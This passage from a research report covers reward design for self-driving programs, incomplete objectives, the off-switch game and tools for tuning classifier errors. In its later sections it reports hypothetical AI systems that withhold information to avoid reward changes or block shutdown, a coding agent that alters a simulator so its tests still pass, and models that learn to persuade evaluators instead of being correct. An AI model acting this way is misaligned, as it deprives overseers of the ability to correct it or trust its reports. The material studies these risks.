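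The returns depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, and sometimes on settings unrelated to safety. For the intersection, Knox and colleagues used the 20-second time limit. With the 60-second limit that the same paper used for intersections with blocked views, a parked car would lose 3 points instead of 1, and the indifference point would fall from 110 metres per collision to about 47. But such errors are small compared with a gap of 2,000 times.

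The calculations also leave out discounting, a standard technique that makes later rewards count for less during training. Knox and colleagues regard it as part of the learning method, not the task, but it can change how much risk the trained program takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a reward 10 seconds away counts for 37 per cent of its value. If the crash penalty is negligible, as in the CARLA example, a car waiting to join a road would earn more discounted reward by pulling out immediately with a 60 per cent risk of a crash than by waiting 10 seconds for a safe gap.

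### Shaping and trial and error

Much of the value of a drive comes when the car arrives, after the program has taken hundreds or thousands of actions. To make learning easier, designers use reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour they expect to lead to good driving. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Some programs lost points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel, and one gained points for overtaking.

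These hints can conflict with safe driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Shaping can also change the accepted level of risk even when the collision penalty stays the same. If the designer in the earlier example adds 1 point per kilometre for staying centred in the lane, driving earns 3 points per kilometre instead of 2, and the indifference point falls from 50 to 33 kilometres per collision.

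Some forms of shaping don't have this problem. In a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives every situation a score, and the shaping rewards only changes in that score. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. If all final situations, including crashes, have the same score, shaping adds the same amount to every drive from a given starting point, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. None of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail offered such a guarantee or separated the hints from the real objective.

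Eight teams also told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a program, watched how it drove, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. The final weight on collisions therefore reflects what helped a particular algorithm learn in a particular simulator, not how bad anyone thinks a collision is. The weights may work less well in other settings or when training runs for longer. They give the algorithm they were tuned for an unfair advantage when researchers compare it with others.

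Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards that the designer keeps separate from the real objective, and when watching the program drive changes the designer's view of good driving. Instead of tuning, they suggest expressing every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If driving had a net benefit of $1 per kilometre and deaths were the only harm, the indifference point would be one death per 11.6 million kilometres. People could then argue about whether that rate was acceptable, which is difficult when the weights are in arbitrary points.

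### The car that never moves

Designers have a practical reason for keeping collision penalties low. A program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it scores best by staying still. It then gets no practice and never improves. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this outcome for two comparison programs whose only reward was −1 for a collision. One of them settled on speeds near zero. A third program, with a more detailed reward that included large safety penalties, drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

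The first result is weak evidence against large penalties, because those programs got no reward for making progress and so had no reason to move, whatever the size of the penalty. The third program is more relevant because it was rewarded for driving forward and was still too cautious.

Knox and colleagues reply that the problem is in how the program learns, so designers should change the training and leave the objective alone. They could start with a program that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it as the program improves. If the reward is 2 points per kilometre and the penalty is 1 point, a program that crashes every kilometre still scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Once it crashes only every 1,000 kilometres, the penalty can rise to almost 2,000 points. Training ends with the full penalty, so the smaller early penalties don't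 change which policy is best. If the program still crashes too often to score above zero under the full penalty, it should stay parked.

This reply seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it and list a demonstration as future work. The last stage could be difficult, because a program that crashes once in a million kilometres gets little practice at avoiding the remaining crashes.

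The same problem affects evaluation by collision rate, since a car can avoid collisions by staying parked. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) therefore prefers a score that counts a drive as successful only if the car reaches its goal without a collision.

### Reward functions since 2024

Recent research has corrected some of these faults, but not consistently. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that many reward functions still gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car had a minor bump at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. Most added the terms together without weights or tuned the weights by hand. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, covered about 100 papers that used CARLA. They listed 38 that penalised deviation from the lane centre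 or planned path, and 11 that ended a drive if the car stayed still for too long. Both reviews include older work, so they show that these habits are widespread but not how quickly they are changing.

A reward function designed by a language model can still include shaping. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, rewards for staying near the centreline were among the ten most common kinds of term the model wrote.

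Newer reward functions have mixed results on the two checks. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores lower than a parked car, so the reward function passes the first check. But the drive continues after a collision, and a car that hits something and still arrives gets 0.25 points, more than a parked car. If a crash does prevent arrival, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the probability of a crash is below 57 per cent.

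The reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. It gives 25 points for arriving. Ignoring the smaller terms for speed and progress, six completed trips would offset the penalty for hitting ten pedestrians. The trained car can be much more cautious than its reward function implies, however, because safe reinforcement learning often adds a separate limit on risk.

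Sometimes a designer can't work out the risk tolerance from the weights alone and has to add up the rewards over whole drives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. Whether waiting can end up penalized more than crashing depends on how often the idling penalty applies and on the other reward terms.

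*CRAFT* (2026) addresses two of the faults. Its collision penalty is larger for high-speed impacts, and it penalises a car for moving slowly only when the path ahead is clear.

The weights matter in systems intended for real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes programs trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy them. They trained the programs by self-play, in which copies of the same program control many of the cars in simulated traffic. Each car received a random weight for collisions, so some drivers were careful and others reckless. The researchers tested the finished program with the highest weight, at which a crash at 10 metres per second loses 2 points. Driving through eight waypoints, about 400 metres at that speed, earns 2 points. The indifference point is therefore about 0.4 kilometres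 per collision, ignoring small shaping terms such as rewards for keeping to the lane centre.

That is thousands of times more lenient than the estimate for drunk teenagers. Yet Sisask and colleagues adapted their reward from Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. A car trained with a low indifference point can still crash rarely, because even a small penalty is enough to make it avoid a collision when doing so loses hardly any progress. The weights matter more when the car has to give up more progress to stay safe, such as by waiting a long time for a gap in traffic.

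The behaviour of the Tartu cars fits this explanation. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1, although random pairing would put such a car in only 19 per cent of pairs. The weight for leaving the road made a difference only up to about 0.25. Above that, cars avoided the road's edge equally well, probably because they gained little by hitting it.

Good results in self-play may not carry over to other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one program with a simple reward function and another with a more complex one. Both had low collision rates among cars that drove as they did, and the rate for the simple reward was close to zero. But both did worse when a standard model of human car-following controlled the other cars. The paper credits Gigaflow's random weights with reducing this problem by exposing the program to more varied drivers.

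The Tartu program also learned to run some red lights without penalty. It lost points for crossing the stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the car could drive around it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulator defined a violation differently. Sisask and colleagues conclude that collisions and departures from the road are still too frequent for real-world use, and suggest adding penalties or learning from human drivers.

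Designers still have few tools for finding such faults before training. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating reward functions apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks, and they consider those checks impractical for some complex driving problems. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the preference check by measuring how well a reward function's rankings agree with a person's, including rankings of policies that can each produce a range of drives. The paper warns that the measure may mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

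## Why an incomplete objective needs human correction

A designer who found that a driving reward tolerated one collision every 50 kilometres could raise the penalty for collisions. But the new reward would still leave out other things people care about, such as whether the car blocks an ambulance or lets another driver merge. The argument that people must be able to change the objective while the system is running rests on two claims. The first is that no designer can list everything people care about in advance. The second is that a system which optimises an incomplete objective hard enough will eventually do more harm than good. The second claim is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions, and the argument also depends on further assumptions about the system and the person correcting it.

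### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation, so that following it always served the employer. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

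Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody thought of a situation, because describing it would have cost too much, or because no court could check whether it had happened. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Steering a machine is like renegotiating a contract, because it lets people make corrections as they learn more.

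Filling one gap in an objective can make another worse. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where speed is easier to reward than cooperation with other drivers. The designer may get better driving overall by weakening the reward for speed.

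Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A worker hired to do the same job will walk around the vase, even if her contract doesn't mention it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to be able to predict which actions a community would condemn. If a system can't do this reliably, it needs people to fill the gaps as they appear.

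### Four attributes and one limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s_1, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

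"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content on a social network. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure.

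Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). It raises the two named attributes together and takes resources from the other two only when it has no spare resources.

| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

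At first the proxy and utility rise together. After (5, 5, 5, 5) they move in opposite directions, and the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy lowers utility by 1.86 points. Someone who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout. The reversal happens because of the squares in the resource limit. Raising an attribute from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of resources, whereas raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15, so moving resources to the named attributes raises utility at first but lowers it later. A person who stops the system at (5, 5, 5, 5) gets a utility of 20, the highest the limit allows.

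### When the loss is certain

A fall from 16 to 14.14 is hardly a disaster. If the recommender had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), full optimisation would even have raised utility from 4 to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases, in which a neglected attribute can fall much further. It concerns the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

which contains the states that are physically possible and worth at least u to the person. Suppose this set is compact for every u, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then take any u, however low, any continuous proxy that rises with each of the attributes it names but omits at least one, and any omitted attribute k. The theorem states that there is a number B such that, if b_k < B, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower. It also works in reverse. If the set isn't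 compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a system can optimise fully without this loss.

Suppose diversity and well-being can go negative, and each point below zero frees one unit of resources for the named attributes. With a minimum of −10, the proxy ends at 15.5 and utility at −4.5. With a minimum of −100, the proxy ends at 24.5 and utility at −175.5. No real community's well-being can fall forever, so the practical concern is how bad things can get before the neglected attribute reaches its minimum.

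The compactness condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources than the last. It fails if attributes can replace one another at a constant rate. Suppose utility is s_1 + s_2 and the limit is s_1 + s_2 ≤ 10. A system that starts at the limit and maximises s_1 can trade one point of s_2 for one point of s_1 indefinitely, and utility will stay at 10.

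Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies only to proxies that give some attribute no weight at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a system which valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, so an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. The theorem doesn't show that such a system would be catastrophic, since it may still give weight to everything else.

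### What correction requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next allow a person to check the state at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the system off. This makes a loss of utility avoidable but doesn't guarantee a gain. A wasteful system could cut diversity and well-being from 6 to 0 each while raising revenue by 0.01, because that still increases the proxy. Utility would drop from 16 to 4.01, possibly before the first check. If the designer can't rule out such behaviour, switching the system off immediately has the best worst case, a gain of zero.

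Useful correction therefore needs an efficient system, one that takes from an unnamed attribute only what it needs to raise the named ones. It also needs a person who can tell which attributes matter most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. For the recommender, this equals 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy names the right pair. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the figures are 0.07 and 0.5, so the person should switch to a proxy that names diversity and well-being. That proxy would also need watching, because if nobody stopped the system it would go past (5, 5, 5, 5) and end at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07).

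Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach works over short distances. The proxy must include the attributes with the highest sensitivities and value them as the person would if everything else stayed at its current level. An efficient system that raises this proxy also raises utility, as long as it stays within a certain distance of the current state. Checks must be frequent enough that the system, at its maximum speed, cannot travel farther than that between them. If the recommender raises both attributes in the proxy by 1 a day, someone who checks daily can stop it after three days, when utility is 20. Someone who first checks after a week will find utility at 14.14.

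The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the person sees the whole state and knows their own utility function. The recommender's designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and for the same reason they may not notice it falling. Correction can still help, since people often recognise a bad result they wouldn't have thought to forbid, such as a broken vase. But it works best when damage shows quickly and someone can repair it, whereas changing a car's objective after a fatal crash can only prevent future crashes.

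People's judgements can also become a proxy for correctness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A person who relies on such a system's account of its own work may therefore see no reason to correct it.

Finally, the system must not hinder the update. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system that predicts a change to its reward function might withhold information to prevent it, because the change would lead to less of what the current function rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that people must be able to turn the system off safely, and that the system must neither block nor force the shutdown, while still doing its job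 well the rest of the time. A pedestrian detector won't block a shutdown, because it only labels images and makes no plans. Blocking is a risk with agents that plan ahead and can affect whether people intervene.

### Limiting side effects

An alternative to monitoring the system is to forbid it to change anything that isn't in the proxy. In the model, any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, because nothing else has changed. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6. If it has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each. Utility then reaches 19.48 without monitoring, close to the 20 that a perfectly timed stop would give.

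The result is worse when there are no spare resources. From (1, 1, 7, 7), which already uses all 100 units, the system can't improve revenue or engagement without taking from diversity or well-being. Utility stays at 16, but a person who allowed the trade and stopped it in time would get 20.

Steering can also get stuck if the proxy can include only two attributes. At (3, 3, 3, 8.54), where utility is 17.54, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so the method described above no longer guarantees an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution combines steering with a limit on side effects. At each check, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one against the other and leaves the rest unchanged. If utility has diminishing returns and the resource limit is convex, as in this example, repeating this leads to the best possible state.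 The combined method requires everything that steering and the side-effect limit each require.

Holding unnamed attributes constant is hard because nobody has told the system what they are. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole instead, but this can be the wrong rule even if the system follows it perfectly. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations on the vase example, the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the patients believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods and harm their recovery. A self-driving car that had to avoid disturbing other traffic couldn't brake hard for a child. Someone still has to decide which side effects are acceptable, so limits on impact can reduce the need for human correction but can't replace it.

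### An agent unsure of its objective

A system might accept correction more readily if it treated its objective as uncertain and a person's intervention as evidence about that objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot instead waits for a person who always makes the right choice, the person will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so the expected value is 6. The robot therefore does best by waiting and not disabling its off switch.

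If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting if e is below 0.4. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good gets 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10e from waiting, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result in a more general version of the game. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, deferring makes sense only if the robot is uncertain.

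The robot's incentive to defer therefore weakens as it becomes more confident. This is reasonable if its confidence is calibrated. But if none of its candidate objectives includes well-being, more data could make it confident in one of them, and it would then ignore the person who could correct it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can always defer to a perfectly rational person who has all the information, but may have new reasons not to defer when the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. For example, a car may brake for a cyclist its passenger can't see, and the passenger may try to cancel the braking. The car would be right to override the passenger in that case, but a car that can override its passenger can also do so when its sensors are wrong.

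A system that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to accept corrections, but someone still has to provide them. It is therefore better to treat uncertainty as a way to make human correction work than as a substitute for it.

### Specifying more of what matters

Designers can improve the objective by adding a third attribute, but utility can still end far below its starting point. With three attributes in the objective, the recommender ends at (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), with a utility of 17.3 instead of 14.1. If the fourth attribute can instead fall to −100 and frees resources as it falls, utility ends at about −75, compared with −175.5 with only two attributes in the objective.

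Designers who include every attribute people value can still get the weights wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off differently than people do. They report that Neth (2026) had criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only proxies that omit attributes. Cross and colleagues prove that if there is a state where no attribute can rise without another falling, and people value that state at η or less, then some proxy of the kind they study will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to an outcome worth η or less.

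In the recommender's worst state of this kind, one attribute is at 10 and the others are at zero, which gives a utility of 10. Smaller errors do less damage. If the proxy gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of the other two attributes, utility ends at 19.0, well above the initial 16. At nine times the weight, it ends at 15.6, slightly below the initial value. In this example, a rough estimate of the weights is much better than leaving attributes out.

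Cross and colleagues also show why testing an objective on most situations may not be enough. In their example of a railway junction with two trains, people assign values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three safe settings of the switches, and 0 to the setting that causes a crash. An agent that agrees on the three safe settings but assigns 1.0 to the crash will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that proxy objectives like this exist, but don't estimate how often training would produce one. They acknowledge that the most natural proxies may turn out to be well aligned.

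A system can learn an objective from people's choices, so nobody has to write it by hand, but it may mistake a means for an end. If a driver takes a longer route to buy petrol, the system might wrongly infer that the driver likes petrol stations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which even slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment.

Even a correct objective doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) consider agents that stop operating when their budget runs out. In their example, an AI assistant gains 10 points if the user is satisfied, loses 20 if the user is dissatisfied, and loses 100 if the user is very dissatisfied. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied,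 for an expected reward of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95 per cent of the time but otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for an expected reward of 4.5.

If the assistant has only 10 points left, however, it can't lose more than 10, because the conversation ends when they run out. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the detailed one 9, so it chooses the riskier answer even though its reward function is correct. The person still bears the full loss. A driving program whose losses stop when a crash ends the drive could have a similar incentive. Correcting the reward for each outcome wouldn't help unless the designer also made the program account for losses after the drive ends.

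### How much information a fixed objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue against relying on better specification. They say it is unclear whether the harmful scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, would be easy to avoid. They ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe, without assuming a list of attributes. Their results apply to consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, and not to objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do.

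They give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this and would probably do little harm, so the danger comes from an agent that is good at optimising the wrong objective.

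Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information required:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v).

The information is the number of bits the proxy carries about the person's true preferences. V is the lowest value that counts as safe, and v is slightly above the value a capable agent would achieve with an objective unrelated to those preferences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V and v, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome succeeds with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. If p is small, the objective has to cover many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

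Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would be impractical. But the theorem's first requirement is to pick out any safe outcome, which may take far less information than describing one in full. If V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, for example, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is a lot of information about preferences but not an impossible amount. Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which they don't measure.

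The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows a system to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real preferences have more structure than either version assumes. For example, someone who learns that people dislike power cuts in hospitals can infer that they would also dislike them in care homes.

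Catastrophe is also a matter of degree. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with two reference points: the value people would get without the agent, and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. If the recommender's users would get 16 without it and the unrelated course of events is worth 0, a fall to 14.14 takes them 12 per cent of the way to 0. That makes the recommender harmful, but few people would call it catastrophic.

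Marklund and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the system optimises, as an alternative to giving it a nearly complete objective. They prove that even an objective with very little information about preferences can improve on having no useful agent if the designer holds the system close enough to a harmless starting policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The recommender behaves the same way, since it does the most good if it stops when the proxy reaches 10. But the proof doesn't specify the right limit, so someone has to find it by observing the results. A tight limit also gives up some of the benefits of a capable system.

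They expect continual updating to help as well, because a person can respond to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about preferences from its surroundings. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Their theorem is therefore an argument against giving a highly capable system a fixed objective, but it doesn't establish that people could correct such a system in time.

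## Controls for adjusting a classifier's errors

Few people could correct a classifier by writing it a new loss function. A passenger can complain that the car keeps stopping for shadows, but the software needs a threshold or a cost matrix, so somebody has to translate the complaint into numbers. Researchers have built four kinds of control that do part of this work:

| Control | What the user supplies | What the system computes |
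|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | A request for more or fewer errors of one kind | Costs that produce the change |
| Elicitation | Choices between pairs of classifiers | Costs that explain the choices |
| Limits | A harm and the highest acceptable rate | A setting that keeps to the rate |
| Sliders | A position between two extremes | A threshold or a weight |

### Asking for fewer errors of one kind

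ManiMatrix, which Kapoor and colleagues built at Microsoft Research in 2010, lets users request changes to the error counts and calculates the misclassification costs itself. The user sees a confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by their true class and the class the system gave them. In one example, the system has labelled six cloudy days as rainy. If the user clicks the down arrow in that cell, the system tries to reduce the count to five.

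The system first works out which labels would satisfy the request. It then calculates how a small change in each cost would move the cases towards those labels, and changes all the costs together in that direction. It uses a binary search to find the step size that changes the cell by exactly one. If no step does so, it reports that the request is infeasible. Users can also lock other cells in a direction, for example to encourage more correct labels for cloudy days, but the system treats these locks only as hints.

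With two classes, each click amounts to a change of threshold. Suppose a pedestrian detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses three people in its test images, to whom it gave probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The false alarms in this table are made up:

| Misses | Threshold | Cost ratio the threshold implies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
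| 0 | 0.05 | 19 | 20 |

The first click adds one false alarm, the second adds three and the third adds 12. A user who stops after the second click has accepted three more false alarms to avoid a miss but refused 12, without having to specify a ratio. But she can't choose which miss to remove. If the person with a probability of 0.4 is standing on the pavement and the one with 0.2 is stepping into the lane, the first click corrects the error that matters less.

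Kapoor and colleagues tested ManiMatrix on 16 people at a software company, all of whom had worked on at least one machine-learning project. The same people also used an interface in which they typed costs into one table and watched the effect on another. The problems had three or six classes, so the confusion matrices had 9 or 36 cells. Some tasks asked participants to match a given confusion matrix, and others asked them to raise or lower the values in certain cells as far as they could.

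| Average | ManiMatrix | Typing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 103.7 seconds | 141.8 seconds |
| Quality gain | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Changes tried | 87.9 | 13.6 |

The quality gain is the improvement towards the goal, as a percentage of all cases in the matrix. Moving from three classes to six slowed people down significantly only when they typed costs. The real difference in time is probably larger than the table shows, because the researchers stopped each task after two or four minutes, and people who typed costs ran out of time twice as often.

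Participants made about five requests per task that the system reported as infeasible. Some of these were surely impossible, since participants kept making requests until the model could improve no further. But the system searches in only one direction from the current costs, so other costs might still satisfy a request it reports as infeasible. Participants also didn't always know when to stop, and sometimes finished with a worse matrix than one they had reached earlier.

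The study shows that people can reach a given pattern of errors faster by editing the errors than by editing the costs. It doesn't show that people would know which pattern to ask for, because the researchers supplied the goals. The researchers also made the target matrices by randomly altering costs, so some set of costs could reach each one.

Overfitting is another concern. ManiMatrix classifies each case with a model trained on all the others, so no case is classified by a model that was trained on its label. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expect the user's changes to carry over to new cases. But someone who makes 88 changes while watching the same cases may still fit up to 36 costs to the peculiarities of those cases, so an engineer should check the result on fresh data.

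The same clicks can also change the model. Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Performance and Preferences*, applied them to settings that control how a classifier learns, such as how closely it fits the training data. On three standard datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as the best model from a computer search of 10,000 combinations of settings. On the first dataset, accuracy was 92.6 per cent, against 91.6 for the search, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.5. This test measured plain accuracy, so it gives little evidence of how well the method works when some errors matter more than others. The system also had to update its results almost instantly, which limited it to about 3,000 training examples with one type of classifier and 400 with another.

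### Building an objective from examples

*QUESTO* (Das, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype of the same name that lets users say which cases matter as well as which kinds of error. A user can mark examples as critical, meaning that the model must get them right, ask for two examples to be put in the same class or in different ones, or have the system ignore examples she considers noise. The system scores each model from 0 to 1 on each of these requests and on ordinary measures such as accuracy, then adds up the scores using weights the user sets with sliders. An automatic search trains 100 models and ranks them by the total.

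A user of QUESTO could mark the image of the man in the lane as critical and leave the image of the woman on the pavement unmarked. The weights are hard to interpret, though. Suppose half the weight goes to accuracy on 1,000 images and half to accuracy on five critical images. One more correct answer raises the total by 0.0005 if the image is ordinary and by about 0.1 if it is critical, which is about 200 times as much. If the user marks five more images as critical, the ratio falls to about 100, even though she hasn't moved a slider or changed her mind about any of the first five.

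Das and colleagues compared QUESTO with writing code and with a fully automatic search for an accurate model. The 16 participants all knew some Python and machine learning. They specified their requests faster in QUESTO than in code, and rated the mental effort at 4.3 out of 10 for QUESTO and 8.9 for code. QUESTO's models were slightly less accurate than those from the automatic search but satisfied more of the participants' requests. This was almost inevitable, because QUESTO selected its models partly on those requests, while the automatic search selected them for accuracy.

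Some participants gave conflicting instructions, such as marking examples as good representatives of a class and later telling the system to ignore a few of them, and QUESTO didn't warn them. Participants also often couldn't tell which of their changes had made a model better or worse. One found it hard to improve a model when making more than four requests at once.

### Inferring costs from choices

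A user who can't say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm may still know which of two detectors she prefers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) use such choices to work out the ratio in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. In the simplest version, they assume that the user attaches a fixed value to each kind of correct answer. Her cost ratio then determines a single best threshold through the formula for the cost matrix, and she likes other thresholds less the further they are from it. A program can therefore find her ratio with a binary search over thresholds.

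Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built a version that searches the thresholds between 0 and 1. In each round it takes five evenly spaced thresholds and asks the user to compare each with the next, which makes four questions. It then keeps half the range, around her favourite. Suppose she considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 0.2, and for simplicity she always prefers the option closer to it:

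| Round | Thresholds | Favourite | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.188, 0.25, 0.313, 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.156, 0.188, 0.219, 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156, 0.172, 0.188, 0.203, 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

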